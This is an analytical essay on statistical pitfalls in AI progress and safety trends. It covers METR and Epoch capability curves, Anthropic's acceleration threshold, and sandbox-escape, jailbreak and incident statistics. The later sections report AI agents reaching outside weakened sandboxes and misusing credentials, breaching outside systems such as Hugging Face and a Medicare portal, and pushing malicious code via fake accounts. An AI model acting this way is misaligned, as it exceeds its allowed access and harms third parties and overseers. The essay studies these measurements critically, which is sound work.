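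This need not contradict Epoch AI's result, because the two analyses cover different periods. The revised suite's data start roughly where the bend in METR's series occurs, so all four curves describe only the fast period and can't show whether progress was slower before it. In the discussion under the post, a researcher on METR's side made much the same point, noting that METR has data back to GPT-2 in 2019. The researcher guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the full range best.

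The post then added the older models. The four curves still scored about equally well, but the older models produced a visible kink that a single smooth curve didn't fit well. The post doesn't test a line with a break, which is the obvious candidate for data with a kink. Epoch AI did test one, along with its two separate lines. The evidence for a change around 2024 is therefore fairly good, but METR's data are little help in determining whether growth has kept accelerating since. The ECI suggests a steady rate after the change, because the record score among reasoning models rose in a straight line until June 2026.

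### Could the two measures share an error?

Agreement between the ECI and the time horizon is less reassuring if they share a flaw or have separate flaws that bias them in the same direction.

METR's weak point is its data on how long the longer tasks take humans. METR reports a concern from Tom Cunningham, one of its researchers, that most of these times are only estimates, so a systematic error in them could distort the acceleration seen in 2025. A statistician who works with METR wrote in the discussion under the curve-fitting post that only about five of the 30 longest tasks had times from people who had completed them.

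Such an error distorts the trend over a short window much more than the long-run trend. METR's tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, or 13 doublings. If the longest tasks really take half as long as METR assumes, the true growth over the whole range is one doubling less, a reduction of about 8%. A series that runs only from 30 minutes to four hours contains three doublings, so the same error would account for a third of its measured growth. A true doubling time of six months would then look like four.

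ErnestScribbler tested several errors of this kind in a reanalysis dated 29 November 2026, which changed METR's doubling times by less than 10%. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the intervals around individual horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but it barely affected the growth rate because it shifted the horizons of old and new models together. A drop in doubling time from seven months to four is a 43% cut, far more than any of these variations produced.

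METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, who finish faster than an average engineer would. That would make long tasks look shorter than they are and likely understate the recent acceleration, whereas overestimated task lengths would overstate it. This bias has not been tested, but ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

The bend in METR's chart probably reflects a real change in how well models do these tasks. The easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes that Nguyen and Fithian identified could also have produced a bend. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes, so models crossed much of this stretch around the time of the supposed break. But Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability on a scale that isn't converted into human time. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to the horizons calculated by METR's usual kind of method.

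Epoch AI points out that its three accelerating measures are weighted towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Developers have targeted these fields, and reinforcement learning works best where checking is automatic. The ECI and the time horizon could therefore have sped up because training improved for the kinds of tasks they contain, while progress on other tasks changed less.

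METR's November update includes tasks that call for judgment, and the results there are weaker. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models have still improved at designing evaluations, from "clearly below the bar" a year ago to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. Two verbal grades a year apart show improvement, but not how fast it happened or whether it sped up. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

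*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a sharper version of this criticism by comparing benchmark trends with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, time horizons extrapolated from the ECI were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a serious problem for anyone who reads a time horizon as the length of job an AI can take over. It is weaker evidence about acceleration, because the benchmark and internal figures could differ by a constant factor and still grow at the same rate. If time horizons double every four months, a 33-fold gap means that real work lags the benchmark by about 20 months.

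Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. This is relevant to the rate of progress, but it covers only four months. In that time, a horizon grows by 100% if it doubles every four months and by 49% if it doubles every seven. METR's usual error for a single model is larger than that difference.

### How the first claims fared against later data

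Results published after a claim test it better than any refit of earlier results, because nobody could have chosen the time window to suit them. The nine months after METR's claim of March 2025 provide such a test. Time horizons would have grown by a factor of 2.4 if they had doubled every seven months, and by a factor of 3.8 at the faster 2024 rate. The measured growth was a factor of about six. Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model at the end of that period, had an estimated time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The bottom of that interval would mean growth by a factor of only 2.3, so the comparison favours the faster rate but doesn't rule out the slower one.

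The next record had the same weakness. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, somewhat above the long-run trend. By March she considered this much too conservative because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. Starting from five hours for Opus 4.5, a seven-month doubling time predicted 6.4 hours for Opus 4.6 and a four-month doubling time predicted 7.7. Both predictions lie within the very wide interval for Opus 4.6. Fitting all the recent models together gives stronger evidence. The interval for the 4.3-month estimate, which was made this way, comfortably excludes seven months, though it is somewhat too narrow because it treats the human task times as exact.

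Epoch AI's claim passed a clearer test. At 9.9 points a year, the fastest earlier rate in the table of starting points, the ECI record would have risen from 153.1 in November 2025 to 158.6 in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, and even the low end of its 90% interval, 159.3, is above that projection. The record rose at 17 points a year over those months, about the same rate as in the period that had led Epoch AI to report an acceleration.

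Predictions of a much larger change were less accurate. Before 2025, ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have produced a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's time horizon was a little over two hours. ryan_greenblatt concluded that progress had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps despite much more reinforcement learning.

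*METR Time Horizons*, however, predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of the computing budget and developers can no longer expand it so quickly. The ECI showed no such slowdown by November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored about 6 points above the trend fitted in September. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports a possible second speed-up at one company, but that finding is based on a different version of the index.

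## How much faster is progress at Anthropic?

Anthropic has tied a safety threshold to its rate of progress. The company wants to know when AI begins to speed up AI development, since each better model could then help build the next one sooner. In April 2026, its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks from its models, said a model would reach the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerated AI development, for example by doubling the pace of progress.

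Anthropic uses a slope ratio to check whether the pace of progress has doubled. If progress has not sped up at all, AI has almost certainly not doubled its pace. But a high ratio is not enough to cross the threshold, because Anthropic still has to find out whether AI, hiring, or extra computing power could have caused the speedup.

### Three breakpoints in April 2026

Anthropic introduced this test in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Its index, the AECI, applies Epoch AI's method to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Anthropic took the best configuration of each of its own models, kept only those that set a record, and fitted one line before a breakpoint and another after it. It did this with three breakpoints, one at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The ratio of the later slope to the earlier one ranged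 from 1.86 to 4.3, so the choice of breakpoint alone could put it above or below 2.

The later line depends heavily on Mythos Preview itself. Anthropic has since published two figures that show how heavily, which a reader quoted in the comments under *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. The eight record-setting models up to Claude Opus 4.6 rise by about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that line. If the later line starts on the old trend at the breakpoint and ends at Mythos Preview,

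slope ratio = 1 + 5.8 / (13.6 × T)

where T is the time from the breakpoint to Mythos Preview, in years.

| Time from breakpoint to Mythos Preview | 2 months | 3 months | 4 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope ratio | 3.6 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 1.9 |

The two ends of Anthropic's range match breakpoints about seven weeks and six months before Mythos Preview, so a single high score could have produced the whole range.

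That score was also uncertain, because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure such a strong model precisely. Anthropic estimated the uncertainty by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and describes the resulting error bars for Mythos Preview as quite large.

Anthropic tried removing families of benchmarks and groups of models, and calls the slope ratio relatively stable. But elsewhere in the card it says the size of the bend varied significantly when it changed the data and the method. It also ran a walk-forward analysis, recalculating the index at each past release date with only the data available then. If every new model had looked like an acceleration when it came out, another apparent acceleration would mean little. The card doesn't give the results of this check, so readers can't tell how unusual Mythos Preview's apparent acceleration was.

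### Why Anthropic did not credit AI

Anthropic accepted that its trend had bent upwards but concluded that AI had not doubled the pace of progress. Its most direct evidence came from interviews with the people behind the gains, who said they had made them without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic admits that this is the evidence it can least support in public, because the details are sensitive. It followed up several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own, and found that each contribution was smaller than people first thought, or different in kind. Anthropic notes that following up only positive claims creates some selection bias.

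Anthropic also pointed out that the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects the work of building it, which only earlier models could have helped with. Any effect of Mythos Preview on research would show up in its successors. This is correct, but it means that an AI-driven acceleration can appear in the slope ratio only after the model responsible has been in use for some time.

The remaining argument relied on a survey in which technical staff said that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Because research also needs computing power to test ideas, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift roughly ten times as large. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* casts doubt on the fourfold figure, if that means AI helped as much as having staff do everything four times as fast. If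 the true uplift was smaller, Anthropic's conclusion in April was safer than the survey implied.

### How the frontier rule left out Opus 4.7

In April, Anthropic said it did not know whether the faster trend would continue. Its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored about 1 point above the old trend line, within the error bars, which is consistent with no acceleration. But Mythos Preview had already scored higher, so Opus 4.7 set no record and did not count toward the slope ratio.

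Suppose Opus 4.7 had counted as much as Mythos Preview, at about the same date. The two models average 3.4 points above the old line, so a breakpoint three months earlier would give a ratio of 2.0 instead of 2.7.

Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the old trend, so a model released during those five months could match that trend exactly without setting a record. Under the rule, a return to the old pace would therefore not have shown up in that period. In May, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 had not advanced the frontier beyond Mythos Preview.

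The rule still makes sense for this threshold, which concerns the most capable models Anthropic can build. Opus models are smaller than Mythos, and *Opus 4.7 Part 1* attributes Mythos Preview's lead over the trend to its extra size. But the size difference weakens the evidence for a faster pace, because the series switched to a larger kind of model just when progress seemed to speed up.

### METR's estimate of 1.9

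METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 people, and published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In their main analysis, they found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the other estimates.

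| Analysis | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It does not cover the choice of models. The wider range comes from different assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. The harder the last few questions on a benchmark are compared with the rest, the larger the gain in capability that a rise from 90% to 95% represents. The assumption matters most for the newest models, which have the highest scores, so it can change the later slope without changing the earlier one much. METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so there is little reason to prefer 1.9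 to some of the lower or higher figures.

METR offered two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it included all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make some of the rise since then an artefact and 1.9 too high. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make their scores a poor guide to Anthropic's progress and 1.4 too low.

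Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a period before late 2025, which also makes the later rate look faster. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) compares the current pace with that of "a year ago", but METR's baseline covers 19 months.

METR based its overall judgment on more than the AECI. Most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but METR would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. Readers can't check all METR's reasons, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

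### What the unreleased models changed

METR's series includes models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that these models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier system card, to about 1.9. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) That difference is well within METR's interval. The unreleased models mattered more for the shape of the trend. With public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. The newer models continued to improve quickly after the jump, which made a lasting change in pace more plausible.

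Some of these extra points are not independent of the public ones. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, noticed that two of them, which METR calls Model 2 and Model 3 Early, have the same dates as public models, and takes each pair to be two versions of the same underlying model. The scores within a pair differ by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the recent rate of 29 points a year.

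Unreleased models also have no release date. According to Brinsa, METR instead used the day when a model became available to most Anthropic employees, which can be much earlier than a public date. Anthropic staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the company published the system card. The old trend rises about 1.6 points in six weeks, so a series that used internal dates for new models and public dates for old ones would exaggerate the acceleration.

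In its summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.2, published on 9 November, METR (2026) revealed that one of the hidden points, Model 3 Early, was a snapshot of that model. METR judged it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. That supports a continued rise, but METR relied partly on information from Anthropic, and a verbal comparison of two models can't show whether the rate was 1.5 or 2 times the old one.

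### Why did Anthropic's trend bend?

METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because an idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas. But Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI, and another researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

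*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model to estimate how much help AI would have to give to double the pace of progress. Suppose half of past progress came from growth in training compute and half from better methods. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, methods must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments, and if the two matter equally, tripling the output takes nine times as much labour. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, allows for a range of assumptions and gets an uplift of 4 to 9 times. She raises this to about 10 for today because good ideas get harder to find over time.

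In informal polls in October, staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times on average. That would be enough for a doubling on Cotra's estimate, but not on Anthropic's estimate from April, which implied that a doubling needed an uplift of about 40. Even if the staff were right about their own productivity, the polls wouldn't establish whether there had been a doubling, and METR considers them very loose evidence.

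Another explanation is that Mythos was a one-off jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may have used more compute than its trend implied to train a larger kind of model. If so, progress could slow again once compute returned to its trend. Opus 4.7's score fitted this well, but the later models do not fit a jump followed by the old slope. dprkay found that METR's data match a jump quite well if the slope also rises afterwards, to 1.63 times its earlier value, or 1.69 times if the rise starts ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview. If this explanation is right, progress did accelerate, but by less than 1.9 times, because the jump explains part of the rise.

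Comparing only Opus models removes much of the effect of model size. dprkay's line for recent Opus models rises by 34.8 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 points a year for Mythos. This is hard to explain if Mythos was the only source of the acceleration. But Anthropic may have used Mythos to train the smaller models, which would let them catch up quickly for a while. The Opus line cannot stay steeper for long without overtaking the larger models.

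A third account, from the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), responds to METR's report by separating the public ECI by developer. The industry-wide break, which Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates to April 2024, then appears mainly in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models show no speed-up that year, but their pace roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company's pace therefore doubled once, at different times, and the industry's pace did not double twice. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's break should not have the same cause as OpenAI's, the large-scale use of reinforcement learning to train reasoning models.

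This is a good challenge to any claim that the break itself shows AI speeding up research. No one had proposed that explanation for OpenAI's break, since coding agents were much weaker in 2024. The challenge is weaker against METR, which also thinks that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. They disagree about what has sustained the faster pace since then. The slope would look much the same whether reinforcement learning was enough by itself or its effect faded while AI assistance took over.

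### What would tell the explanations apart

Anthropic's next few models should show whether the jump was temporary. If the recent rate is 29 points a year, and that is 1.9 times the earlier rate, the earlier rate was about 15 points a year. The explanations then imply roughly the following rates for the coming year.

| Explanation | Points a year |
|---|---|
| One-off jump, then the old pace | 15 |
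| Jump, then a moderately faster pace | 25 |
| One lasting break | 29 |
| AI assistance with a growing effect | More than 29, and rising |

Suppose Anthropic produces a record-setting model every two months, and AECI scores scatter around their trend by 1.2 points, as ECI scores do. Four models over six months would then give a slope with a standard error of about 3 points a year, enough to distinguish a trend of 15 points a year from one of 29. Distinguishing 25 from 29 would take six models over ten months, and even then the evidence would be borderline. If AECI scores are noisier, as the wide error bars suggest, both comparisons would take longer.

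A slope that stayed at 29 would not identify the cause, because either reinforcement learning or AI assistance could have produced a single, lasting increase in the rate. In Cotra's model, the uplift from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the faster pace, because ideas get harder to find. A slope that kept getting steeper would be evidence for AI assistance, although a second change in training methods could also steepen it.

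OpenAI's trend would be a better test. If coding agents caused Anthropic's speed-up, they should also be speeding up other companies that use them heavily, and OpenAI's trend should show a second break after the one in 2024. If Anthropic was only catching up in reinforcement learning, there is no reason to expect OpenAI to speed up again. Fable 5.2's record score in November does not test this, because it is another Anthropic model. Training compute figures would help answer the other question, whether Mythos was a one-off jump, by showing how far Mythos Preview's compute was above Anthropic's usual growth trend.

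The dates of any further changes could also help show whether AI is causing the acceleration. dprkay expects a long delay between a model's first use and its effect on later models, because training takes time and researchers have to learn to use the new tool. An acceleration that began in October 2025 cannot be due to Mythos Preview, which staff first used in February. Further accelerations some months after each major internal release would be much harder to explain without AI.

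### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

Anthropic changed its threshold in July 2026. According to Cotra, the new threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the acceleration is plausibly attributable to AI. Counting expected progress partly addresses Anthropic's point in April that the slope measures past progress. A plausible link to AI is also easier to establish than a proven one, so meeting the threshold now depends more on the ratio between the two rates.

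In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version of its report gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, though a factor above 2 also seemed plausible. METR calculated a ratio of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

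Anthropic's September system card, for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, described the model's ability to accelerate internal research as in line with current trends. That does not show whether the pace had doubled, because the current trend may already include the acceleration. In early November, Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra argues from METR's findings that it has already met it. A few days after the filing, Anthropic did not declare the threshold met for Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026) objected to that decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

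METR's estimate of 1.9 cannot settle the disagreement. Its interval extends well above and below 2, and its baseline is the average rate over 19 months, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic had once sustained 17 points a year without much help from AI, which is faster than the 15-point average, a current rate of 29 would be only 1.7 times as fast.

The wording of the threshold matters about as much. If AI accounts for 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone has multiplied the pace by about 1.7. The April policy required AI to cause a doubling, so this would fall short. Under the July policy, as Cotra describes it, the whole acceleration counts once AI is a plausible cause, so a ratio of 1.9 is close to the threshold.

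## Can a safety improvement come from the choice of comparison?

Claude Fable 5.2, which achieved a record score in November, is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has extra cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and organisations must apply to use Mythos. Some headlines described Mythos 5.2 as both more capable and better behaved, including *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) and *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026).

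A sandbox is a closed environment that limits the files, tools and networks an AI agent can reach. Anthropic tested its models in deliberately weakened sandboxes, and Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios. That rate is 92% lower than the 39% for Mythos 5, two versions earlier, but only 6% lower than the 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5.

Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, reports that the test has more than 1,800 scenarios. The intervals below assume 1,800 independent scenarios for each model.

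| Model | Used outside material | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 37–41% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 4.2–6.2% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 2.6–4.2% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 2.4–4.0% |

Chance can't explain the gap between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. The gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is about four scenarios, which chance could explain. The data are compatible with a true rate for Mythos 5.2 between 1.3 points below and about 1 point above that of Opus 5.5.

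Both comparisons are legitimate. A company replacing Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.2 gets a much better-behaved model, but there is almost no evidence that Anthropic has improved on its best previous result.

The larger comparison also starts from an unusually bad model. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested. The next model would probably have looked better even without any improvement in training, just as a temperature series that starts in 1998, an unusually hot year, understates later warming. Readers would need the same test's results for models older than Mythos 5 to tell whether the next model improved on those too.

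### Reaching outside and misusing what is there

The size of the improvement also depends on what counts as misbehaviour. In late November, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) presented another Anthropic test, Siren, which gives a model a routine task and leaves something useful just outside a weak sandbox. Siren has more than 1,700 scenarios built from 26 environments. It records whether the model reaches outside the sandbox, whether it uses what it finds, and whether that use goes beyond any reasonable reading of its instructions.

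On the last of these measures, which Anthropic calls misaligned use, Faisal gives 25.8% for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and 0.6–1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the three Claude 5.5 models, a fall of at least 16-fold from Mythos 5 to the newest models. But the newest models still reached outside in 21–32% of scenarios. Even if Mythos 5 had reached outside every time, that rate would have fallen at most about fivefold. "Less misuse after escaping" therefore describes the results better than "fewer sandbox escapes".

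Mythos 5.1 looks safer on one measure and less safe on another. It misused outside material half as often as Mythos 5, but Anthropic reported in its September system card that the model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, more often following instructions to assert things it knew to be false.

All six models faced the same Siren scenarios, which removes one source of false trends. When Anthropic's instructions named the type of sandbox and listed six rules about its boundary, each model became 68–96% less likely to reach outside it. A company that added such rules between testing one model and the next could therefore report a large safety gain even if the model itself had not changed.

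Scenarios that share an environment also carry less information than independent ones. With about 65 scenarios per environment, even a weak correlation of 0.05 between their outcomes would make 1,700 scenarios equivalent to only about 400 independent ones and double the width of the intervals. The fall from 25.8% would still be clear, but the differences among the four newest models (0.6% to 1.6%) might not be.

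### Two models and a 40-fold gain

Experts at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, look for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that get round a model's protections across many kinds of harmful request. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared two models released six months apart and found that the newer one took 40 times as much expert effort to break. In a talk titled *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) gives the times as about 10 minutes for the older model and 7 hours for the newer one.

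AISI limited the claim to certain models and categories of request, and the 40-fold figure concerns biological misuse. The government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, described the change as an increase "from minutes to several hours between model generations". That sounds like a general shift, although the release also said that every system remained vulnerable and that protection varied across companies.

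Two points always lie exactly on a line, so they can't show how far a typical model strays from the trend. Extrapolating the line quickly gives absurd results. Another 40-fold rise would bring the time to 280 hours after six months, and a further one to 11,200 hours, more than five years of full-time work. AISI made no such projection and warned readers not to treat its report as a forecast.

Luck in the search may matter too. Suppose an expert is equally likely to hit on a successful attack in any minute of searching. Two equally well-protected models, each attacked once, would then give times that differ by a factor of r or more with probability

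2 / (1 + r)

Luck alone would produce at least a tenfold difference 18% of the time, and at least a 40-fold difference 4.9% of the time. Real searches are probably more regular than this calculation assumes, which would make a 40-fold difference less likely to arise by luck. But AISI had studied more than 30 systems by then, and 30 systems make 435 pairs, so the 4.9% doesn't apply to a pair that someone picked because it was striking.

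The improvement was probably real for biological misuse, where developers had concentrated their effort, but it was much narrower than a general improvement in safeguards. Davies reports that breaking a model's protections took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, a 30-fold difference that was nearly as large as the difference between models. Newer models are also not automatically safer. Davies found that more capable models were barely better at resisting attacks, and capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

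A frontier series would be a poor fit for this subject because, although the best model sets the limit of what AI can do, someone planning harm can pick the most weakly protected model that is capable enough. Davies found open-weight models, which anyone can download, 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, and AISI put them only four to eight months behind in capability. AISI's report covers only models released by October 2025, so its 40-fold figure doesn't cover safeguards introduced in the past year.

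### Counting incidents

Incident counts record real events, but they don't come from a fixed test and usually lack a denominator, such as the number of tasks run. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reported that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. A reader could conclude that the agents behaved worst in early summer and then improved.

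Reporting delay alone could produce the same pattern. Suppose a company has 10 incidents every month and needs time to find, investigate and publish each one. Here is what a reader might see in mid-October.

| Month of incident | May | June | July | August | September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Share published by mid-October | 90% | 80% | 60% | 30% | 10% |
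| Published incidents | 9 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

The published count falls by 89% while the true rate stays constant. Delays of this length occur in practice. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the government did not learn until September that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. A fairer comparison would count, for each month, only the incidents published within a fixed time after they happened, such as three months.

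Early counts may also be low because companies often start looking for incidents only after something prompts them. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, Anthropic says it began reviewing its own records after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nine days after that disclosure, Anthropic announced that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. A count by date of disclosure would show a sudden cluster in July, partly because OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's search.

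A fourth case turned up in August. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed some tests with internet access. Staff found these tests while gathering material for METR, and one contained an incident from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

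The two searches give rates of one incident in 47,000 transcripts and one in 120 million. The apparent 2,600-fold improvement is meaningless because the second search added a huge number of transcripts where such an incident was much less likely, including many from evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A useful denominator counts opportunities for the failure, such as tests in which the model could reach the internet.

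Disclosure rules also change the count. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. A series that spans that date mixes voluntary and compulsory disclosure. A company that discovers an incident late can also comply with the law and still report it many months after it happened.

Incidents can also reach public databases late. The AI Incident Database collects cases that people submit, mostly from news reports. The 2024 edition of Stanford University's *AI Index Report* gave 123 incidents from this database for 2023. The 2025 edition reported 233 for 2024 and a rise of 56.4%, which implies a revised figure of 149 for 2023. The count for 2023 had grown by about a fifth, presumably because of late submissions. With the original figure, the rise would be 89%, and that comparison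 has the advantage of giving both years a similar amount of time for late submissions. Neither percentage measures the change in risk per use, because people also used AI far more in 2024 and journalists wrote more about it.

Finally, analysts have to decide what counts as one incident. In AISI's tests of Mythos 5, the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A database could record this as one incident or nine. The rate is 21%, with a 95% interval of 11–35%. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, which was then standard in its cyber tests but no longer is. Later models may therefore cause fewer real-world incidents in AISI's tests simply because they can't reach the outside world.

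### Waymo's 270 million miles

Some safety claims do have a large, suitable denominator. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

Sampling noise adds little uncertainty here. If human drivers had four injury crashes per million miles, they would have had 1,080 over 270 million miles, and Waymo's cars would have had about 194. Chance variation in a count of 194 would put the reduction between about 79% and 85%. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about whether the human drivers drove on similar roads in similar conditions.

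The June end date leaves out some unfavorable events. Fortune also reported that California barred Waymo from freeways on 11 November, after several of its cars had entered a construction closure, and that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that the company had issued two safety recalls by the end of the month.

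This is not evidence that Waymo chose the date to hide anything. The window closed months before the freeway ban, and crash data take time to collect. Waymo says the construction closure caused no collisions or injuries, so extending the window to November would not have added it to the injury figures. A measure of injury crashes excludes near misses and traffic violations regardless of when the window ends.

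The later months would also have had a limited effect on the average. If Waymo's cars had driven another 50 million miles and crashed as often as human drivers over those miles, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 69%. The main claim therefore depends little on the end date. For the same reason, a long cumulative record can hide a sharp recent deterioration, so someone deciding whether the cars are safe now should ask for the latest quarter's figures separately.

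Even 270 million miles is a small sample for the rarest outcomes. American drivers have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so they would have had about three deaths over that distance. A record of no deaths would be only weak evidence that the cars were less deadly.

### What it means to find no failures

That last judgement follows from a simple rule. If a model fails with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, its chance of getting through n runs without failing is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% limit is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

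(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln(0.05), which is 2.996. After 100 runs without a failure, the upper limit is about 3%. After 3,000 such runs, it is about 0.1%, which would still mean up to 1,000 failures in a million uses. For Waymo, zero deaths in 270 million miles would give an upper limit of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for human drivers.

The runs must be independent. If a tester repeats 30 scenarios 100 times each, and a model nearly always does the same thing in a given scenario, the 3,000 runs provide little more information than 30 would. The upper limit is then closer to 10% than to 0.1%.

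*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports that when Anthropic combined its three mitigations, five of the six models in Siren showed no misaligned use, while Mythos 5 had a rate of 0.1%. If each model ran all 1,700 scenarios, Mythos 5's rate represents one or two cases, and the upper limit on the true rate for each of the other five is about 0.18%. The results therefore don't show that the newer models were safer than Mythos 5 with the mitigations in place.

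The rule also fails if a developer repeats the test until a clean result appears, as with benchmark reruns. If the true failure rate is 1%, five batches of 100 runs have a 90% chance of including at least one with no failures.

### When one model gets a harder search

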